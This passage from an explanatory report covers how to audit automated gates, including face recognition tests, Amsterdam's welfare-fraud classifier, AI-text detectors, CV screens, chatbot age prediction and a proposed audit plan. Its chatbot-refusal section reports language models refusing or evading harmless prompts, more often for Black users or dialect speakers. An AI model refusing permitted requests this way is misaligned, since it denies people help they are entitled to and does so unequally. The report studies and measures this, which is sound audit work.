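| Thresholds | Many, but none tied to a particular gate | Five, without identifying the one police use | Several, including 25 for ages 13 to 17 |

The National Physical Laboratory's report is particularly good on method. The laboratory discloses that staff marked the eye positions by hand in 28 photos with odd results, that it left out comparisons between a pair of identical twins, and that it counted a photo the software could not process as a search with no candidate. It also publishes standard errors. For white people at a threshold of 0.80, the error rate and its standard error are both 0.04%, as happens when one volunteer causes all the errors, so readers can see how little evidence supports that rate. But without the threshold that police use in operation, they cannot tell which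 column of results describes a real police search.

Yoti's figure for ages 13 to 17 is a pooled rate, which makes the software look better than it is, but NIST's results for Yoti give readers an independent check. Outsiders cannot repeat any of the three tests because the photos are private. Privacy is a good reason to withhold the photos, but withholding them makes the other details more important.

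Live systems need the same disclosure. According to Statewatch's *England police use of facial recognition technology growing rapidly*, the Metropolitan Police publicised the results of its Croydon pilot without releasing the full evaluation. The force told Statewatch that its annual report would cover the project. In Western Australia, police scanned 1,380,882 faces in a five-month trial and reported nine incorrect alerts, but Civil Liberties Australia disputed how they had calculated the error rate, according to Bot Mutiny. If police always published the number of faces scanned, alerts and errors, each side could calculate the rate it considers relevant. Some UK forces cannot publish these figures for searches of stored images because they have not logged every search, according to CaraComp.

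### Who commissions, who sets the threshold and who publishes

Any developer can submit an algorithm to NIST, which publishes the results whether they are good or bad. But developers can choose not to submit, or can submit a version that differs from the one they sell. NPL is independent of the vendors, but the Home Office bought the police database software, commissioned the test and published the results. Anyone who wants to reproduce extracts from the 2025 Cognitec report needs NPL's approval, whereas extracts from Mansfield's 2023 report on NEC's software can be reproduced if they credit the source and are not taken out of context. The stricter rule may discourage the public checking that the report makes possible.

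Essex Police behaved better than the national bodies in several ways. It commissioned two studies, stopped using its cameras after the first, and published both. But it chose its own threshold after seeing the results. Paul Taylor, the Police Chief Scientific Adviser, told the force not to go below 50 unless there was an exceptional need, and advised against going above 55 because it would miss more offenders. Lowering the threshold to 51 would have increased identifications by 1.7% and false alarms by 0.23%, which he thought was not necessarily worthwhile. He weighed the two errors reasonably, but the people who risk a wrongful stop had no part in the decision. The force's summary lists thresholds at which NPL judged the software equitable, but omits NPL's finding that 50 was not equitable with a watchlist of 18,000 faces. The ethics committee advised the force not to ignore either study,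 and to ask the two research teams together why their results differed.

The Home Office plans to choose settings for its new national search service using NPL's test results. Using a test to choose a threshold is sensible, but results from the same test then make the threshold look better than it is. An auditor can avoid this by choosing the threshold with half the volunteers and reporting the error rates for the other half.

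A contract can settle the remaining questions before anyone knows the results. Under such a contract, a body outside the operator would set the maximum error rates, the auditor would have the right to publish by a fixed date, and the regulator would receive the findings on the same day as the operator. If NPL's contract had included that last term, the ICO would have learned of the bias in the police database in 2024.

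## Applying the method to other automated gates

Facial age estimation is unusually easy to test because it has four advantages that few other automated gates share. A passport records a date of birth, so a tester can check whether an age estimate is right. The software produces a number, so the tester can try any threshold. NIST holds millions of photos that developers have never had, and it sells no face software.

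| Gate | Checkable truth | Numeric score | Large sealed test set | Independent tester |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Welfare-fraud screening | Partly, through a caseworker's judgment | Yes | No | Rarely |
| Detectors of AI-written text | Yes, unless a person and an AI both worked on the text | Usually | Possible, but soon out of date | Yes |
| Hiring screens | No | Usually | No | Partly, since employers pay for audits |
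| Chatbot refusals | Disputed | Often hidden | Mostly public prompts | Yes, for models anyone can download |
| Chatbot age predictors | Yes | Hidden | No | Not yet |

The most important requirement is a way to verify whom the gate should have admitted, because without it a tester cannot count false blocks or false passes.

### Welfare applications in Amsterdam

Amsterdam tried to build a fair classifier, called Smart Check, to choose which welfare applications to investigate. The Pulitzer Center reports that the city gave journalists several versions of it, along with its results for real applicants. Smart Check calculated a risk score from 15 features, none of which explicitly recorded sex or ethnicity, and flagged anyone who scored above 0.56. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, an investigator could then ask for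 the applicant's bank statements, summon them to a meeting or visit their home, but a flag did not lead to automatic rejection.

The city trained the software on past investigations, using caseworkers' judgments of which applications had been "investigation-worthy", and admitted that these labels were open to interpretation. If caseworkers had been too suspicious of immigrants, the software would have learned to flag immigrants too often, and a test against the same labels would have scored those flags as correct.

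Lighthouse Reports calculated four measures for the first version, which show how much the choice of denominator matters.

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who did not need investigating | 25.9% | 43.9% |
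| Wrong flags, as a share of all flags | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The software treated Dutch applicants worse by the last measure and non-Dutch applicants worse by the others. The city chose to equalise the second measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly across groups.

That choice had a weakness, because the second measure divides by all applicants, including those the city was right to investigate. The figures imply that 53% of the Dutch applicants and 40% of the non-Dutch ones did not need investigating. If the city had lowered the second measure to 13.7% for non-Dutch applicants as well, the software would still have flagged 34% of the non-Dutch applicants who did not need investigating, compared with 26% of the Dutch ones. The third measure, the false positive rate used in face testing, better describes an innocent person's risk of being flagged.

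Before using Smart Check on live cases, the city ran it on applications from April 2021 to March 2022 and asked experts to re-examine the ones it flagged. The software was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. The city almost eliminated this gap by changing how much each past case counted in training. It gave more weight to Western applicants who had needed investigating and non-Western applicants who had not, and less weight to Western applicants who had not needed investigating and non-Western applicants who had.

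The correction widened other gaps. The groups now differed more in the share of flags that were wrong, and full-time parents fared worse compared with other applicants. A more accurate classifier can narrow several gaps at once, although Chouldechova's theorem prevents it from closing all of them. Lighthouse Reports overstates the tradeoff when it writes that reducing one kind of bias will always increase another if base rates differ.

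From June to August 2023 the city used the corrected version on all new applications, and the bias reversed. The software was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. It led to more investigations, although the city had wanted fewer, and was barely better than caseworkers at finding applications worth investigating. The city shelved it that November.

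The extra investigations probably happened because the threshold of 0.56 was too low for live use. More than half of the training cases were worth investigating, but caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of applicants. A higher threshold would have reduced the number of flags, but the low threshold does not explain why the bias changed direction. The correction may have overshot, the mix of applicants may have changed, or the change may be partly due to chance, since the pilot lasted only three months.

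Several practices from face testing would work here unchanged. A city can test at the threshold it uses in practice, report the two kinds of error separately and count the people it investigates needlessly. It can also calculate error rates for combined groups. Lighthouse Reports received results for only one characteristic at a time, so nobody outside the city could check how non-Western women fared.

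For welfare software, the correct labels should instead come from caseworkers who do not know the software's scores. They should judge a random sample of applications, including some that it did not flag. A city should also keep sending some applications through the old process for comparison. Amsterdam could no longer make that comparison once software had replaced its caseworkers, who had biases of their own and had wrongly investigated women more often than men. A permanent sealed test set would not work, because welfare rules and applicants' circumstances change.

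### Detectors of AI-written text

A university operates a gate when it runs essays through an AI-text detector and sends flagged students to a misconduct hearing. A false block is an accusation against a student who wrote her own essay. Testers can easily measure false blocks using essays from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, which are almost certainly human work. To measure false passes, they need text from current AI models, and this part of the test set goes out of date with each new model.

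The best-known result comes from a 2023 paper, *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*. Weixin Liang and colleagues ran seven detectors on 91 English-exam essays by non-native speakers. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61% of these essays as AI-generated, but they rarely flagged essays by American 13- and 14-year-olds. Many detectors at the time treated predictable wording as a sign of AI, and people writing in a second language tend to use more common words. When the researchers had ChatGPT enrich the vocabulary of the exam essays, the detectors flagged only about 12%.

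Those rates describe old products. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) found that the best commercial detector, Pangram, could keep its false positive rate at or below 0.5% and still catch nearly all AI text. At 0.5%, a university that checks 20,000 honest essays a year would wrongly accuse about 100 students. Because this is an overall rate, most of those students could still be second-language writers.

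A vendor might answer the 2023 criticism by running its new detector on the same 91 essays. Even if the detector made no errors, its true error rate could be as high as 3.3%, by the 3/n rule. The essays are also public, so the vendor might have trained the detector on them.

Universities can test AI-writing detectors at the threshold they use and report both kinds of error, just as an age-check operator can. They need to compare different groups, since first language and level of English probably matter more than birthplace or skin tone. The method fails when a student drafts an essay and asks a chatbot to correct the grammar, because people disagree about whether the result is AI-written. Second-language writers, the group most at risk, have more reason to ask for that help, so their essays are the hardest to label reliably.

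### Hiring screens and the meaning of "qualified"

Suppose software scores 1,000 CVs and passes the top 100 to a recruiter. To count false blocks, an auditor needs to know which of the 900 rejected applicants were qualified. The employer learns how well the people it hires perform, but not how the others would have done. Past recruiters' decisions are a poor substitute, because software that copied their prejudices would get a perfect score. Managers' ratings have the same problem, and two managers may disagree about whether a job needs a degree.

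Since July 2023, New York City has required employers to have a bias audit before they use AI to screen staff, according to Lighthouse Reports. The audit compares selection rates, so it doesn't have to determine who is qualified. If the software passes 40% of men and 30% of women, the impact ratio for women is 30 ÷ 40, or 0.75. The rules also require ratios for combinations of sex and ethnicity, which many face tests omit. But an impact ratio doesn't distinguish wrongful rejections from correct ones, and an employer could achieve a ratio of 1 by choosing at random.

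Researchers can also test a CV screen without deciding which applicants are qualified, by changing only the name on a CV. A fair screen should give the same CV the same score whatever name is on it. Kyra Wilson and Aylin Caliskan (2024) used this method in *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, with over 500 CVs, over 500 job descriptions and three language models. The models significantly favoured names associated with white people in 85.1% of tests and names associated with women in 11.1%. In some comparisons, names associated with Black men were at a disadvantage in every test.

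These percentages are shares of tests, so they don't show how many applicants would get a different result. A name could lower a score slightly in every test without moving anyone below the cut-off, or it could keep hundreds of people from getting an interview. An auditor should repeat the name swap at the employer's own cut-off and count the applicants whose result changes. A name swap also misses indirect bias, such as a penalty for career gaps that falls mostly on mothers. Whether that penalty is an error depends on whether an unbroken career is a qualification for the job, and testing the software can't establish that.

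### When a chatbot refuses

Chatbots refuse requests that they or a separate filter judge to be dangerous. A false block here is the refusal of a harmless request. Testers measure false blocks using harmless prompts that sound alarming, such as "How can I not bomb the test at school?" *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) uses XSTest, a public set of such prompts, to compare how often different filters wrongly label them unsafe.

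The resulting false positive rate is a share of prompts rather than people. To compare groups, a tester has to write the same request as different people might write it, because software that classifies text can misread dialect. *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (2025) reports that one emotion classifier's false positive rate was 25% on texts with few features of African American English and 60% on texts with many. That classifier doesn't control access, but a filter that does could also misread harmless messages in dialect as hostile.

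*Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) measured refusals by Gemma-3, a Google model that anyone can download. The model evaded 28.6% of prompts without openly refusing when the user's profile stated that they were Black, compared with 20.0% when it stated that they were white. The rate was 5.3% when the prompts were in African American English with no stated identity, so a test that varied only the dialect would have missed most of the problem.

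The results also depended on what counted as a refusal. Gemma-3 openly refused only 38 times in the test, and the stated white profile received 15 of those refusals, more than any other profile. An auditor who counted only open refusals would have concluded that white users fared worst. The rates, however, count evasions of all kinds, and an evasion is an error only if the prompt should have received a direct answer.

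As in Amsterdam, correcting one bias can create another. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B, an older model from Meta, refused 11% of prompts in both standard and African American English when it received the two versions together. After training intended to make it fairer, it refused 2.85% of the standard prompts and 5.46% of the African American English prompts, almost twice the rate. The model also tended to refuse a prompt again once it had refused it, so repeated runs of the same prompt add little information.

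People may disagree about whether a request is harmful, so testing across languages adds a difficulty that testers of face systems don't have. *AfriGuard* (2026) pairs prompts in ten African languages with English translations, so a tester can compare responses to the same request. It also measures how much annotators in each language agreed on whether a prompt was safe. Where agreement is low, a tester should report the disputed prompts separately instead of counting every refusal as right or wrong.

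Testers can still measure each type of error separately, compare groups defined by more than one trait, and send prompts to the live product even when its threshold is secret. They usually cannot count the people affected, because only the company knows who sends which requests. Account restrictions are even harder to test from outside, since a company may base them on months of private conversations. No major chatbot developer appears to have published its rate of wrongful account restrictions broken down by users' language, dialect or ethnicity.

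### Guessing a chatbot user's age

OpenAI began using age prediction in ChatGPT in January 2026. Its software uses signals such as the topics a user discusses, the times of day they use the chatbot and the age of their account to estimate whether they are under 18. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026), users whose age is uncertain get the teenage version by default, which restricts some content. An adult misclassified as a minor can send a selfie or an identity document to a company called Persona.

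OpenAI's help page *Age prediction in ChatGPT* describes the prediction as "not perfect" but gives no error rate, overall or for any group. The Decoder, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that the software had classified about 12% of minors as adults, when about 100 million minors were using ChatGPT each week. If that rate applied to all of them, about 12 million minors would have been treated as adults. The report does not break the rate down by sex or language.

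Age classifiers also mistake adults for teenagers. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes adults stuck in the teenage version who thought that proving their age would invade their privacy. Such complaints show that false blocks happen, but not how often.

*Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (OpenAI, August 2026) announced new published tests, but these measure how OpenAI's models handle subjects such as self-harm with young users, not how well the software identifies those users. Torney and Radesky, in *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens*, pointed out that nobody outside the company knows how well the software detects teenagers who gave a false age. Their organisation, Common Sense Media, tested ChatGPT with over 4,000 prompts before and after the launch of the teenage version. Fowler (2026), in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We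 tested it with 4,000 prompts*, reports that a tester posing as a 13-year-old discussed harming herself for 15 minutes without triggering an alert to a parent. This failure happened after the age check, and it would matter even if the age predictor made no mistakes.

There is little evidence on similar products. Australia's trial covered nine suppliers that infer age from behaviour or records, but according to the Age Check Certification Scheme's *Age Assurance Technology Trial Part E* (2025), it assessed them from documents and interviews and recorded accuracy "as claimed". The report warned that some systems risked bias and that telling a 13-year-old from a 16-year-old was difficult. Lueks and colleagues found no clear data on how well age inference works. They say it cannot work well on a new account, so a teenager could avoid it by opening new ones often.

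*Implicit Minor Detection from Multi-Turn Dialogue in High-Risk AI Interactions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) measured errors on 1,665 artificial conversations in Chinese. The system identified 90.4% of the minors, and 93.6% of the people it labelled as minors were minors. These figures imply that it mistook about 6% of adults for minors. But half of the test cases were minors. If only one user in ten were a minor and the error rates stayed the same, about 62% of the people it labelled as minors would actually be minors.

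The system also has to decide whether to consider the user's age. In a separate test, it did so in 86% of the cases where it should have. If failures at this step were independent of failures in judging age, the system would identify only about 78% of minors. When it finds too little evidence, it treats the user as an adult, whereas ChatGPT chooses the teenage version. Two products with equally good software could therefore make opposite mistakes about users who reveal little about their age.

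The speaker's age in an artificial conversation is known only because someone chose it before generating the text. The test therefore shows whether software can recover the clues in such conversations, not whether real teenagers leave the same clues. People also find the task hard. Fifty adults who read 40 conversations, most chosen to be difficult, were right 72.6% of the time overall but only 54.8% of the time on the borderline ones, so human review would be a weak fallback for uncertain cases.

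### An audit plan for a chatbot age predictor

Suppose a chatbot company wants to know whether its age predictor misclassifies some groups more often than others. *Reconceptualizing Age Assurance as a Sociotechnical Problem* (2026) distinguishes a claim that someone is over or under an age limit from an estimate of their age in years. The company's audit would test the first kind, because the product acts only on whether a user seems to be under 18.

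The auditor starts by choosing groups that the predictor might misclassify because of the signals it uses. A predictor that uses language and topics could misclassify people because of their dialect, so the plan combines sex with four language groups: native speakers of standard English, speakers of African American English, people who write English as a second language, and people who chat in Spanish. Teachers, parents and adults studying for school exams form another group because they discuss schoolwork, as teenagers do.

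The most important minors to test are those who gave an adult's date of birth, since the company already knows the ages of those who told the truth. The auditor recruits them through schools and parents and promises not to tell the company who they are until their results are recorded. Birth certificates or school records establish their ages. Adults prove their ages by showing a document to the auditor but not to the company. Withholding the document from the company would be essential at OpenAI, which stops predicting a user's age once Persona has verified it.

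A sealed test set like NIST's is impossible, because each company's predictor depends on its own private records. The auditor can get much of the same protection by controlling the order of events. On an agreed date, the company saves every account's score and classification in a file, along with the software version and the live threshold. It gives the auditor a digital fingerprint of the file, which would reveal any later change. The auditor names the test accounts only after receiving the fingerprint, so the company cannot treat those accounts specially. The auditor never needs to read anyone's conversations.

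The pass mark requires the whole 95% confidence interval to lie below a limit in every group.

| People tested | Groups | People per group | Limit on errors | Most errors allowed per group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17-year-olds | 8 | 850 | 15% admitted as adults | 107 |
| 13- to 15-year-olds | 1 | 1,850 | 5% admitted as adults | 74 |
| Adults aged 18 to 24 | 8 | 1,850 | 5% treated as minors | 74 |
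| Older adults who often discuss schoolwork | 1 | 1,850 | 5% treated as minors | 74 |

The numbers are large because the product has to pass 18 separate tests. If its true error rate is 10% for 17-year-olds and 3% for everyone else, it has about a 90% chance of passing them all. If its true error rate in any one group is at the limit, it has about a 2.5% chance of passing in that group. Paying each of the 25,300 people the audit needs $50 would cost about $1.3 million. A large company can afford that, but a small one would have to test fewer groups or choose limits further from its expected error rates.

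Even a product that passes can misclassify many people. If it has 20 million users aged 18 to 24 and treats 3% of them as minors, 600,000 adults will get the restricted version. The auditor should report how many adults in each group are restricted, how many of them get the restriction lifted, and how long that takes.

Predictions change as an account builds up a history, so testing on one date is not enough. A teenager who gets the adult version for one week each month would count as a success or a failure depending on the day of the test. The company therefore saves all the scores again one and two months later. The pass mark applies to the first date, but the auditor also reports how many people the software misclassified on at least one of the three dates, and gives separate results for accounts less than a month old.

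After the audit, the company runs every new version of the predictor on the saved account histories of participants who agreed to this. Each quarter the auditor also recruits a new sample a tenth the size of the original, including 680 17-year-olds. If the audit found a false-pass rate of 10% among 17-year-olds and the new sample's rate is above 13%, the increase is unlikely to be due to chance, and the auditor repeats the full test. A sample that small could miss a change in a single group, so the auditor should repeat the full test every year anyway.

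For each language, the company can also record daily how many accounts the software moves to the teenage version and how many of their owners then prove they are adults. It should not use these counts as error rates. If verified adults leave the prediction system, as they do at OpenAI, the number of new false blocks may fall simply because the people the software misjudges have already left.
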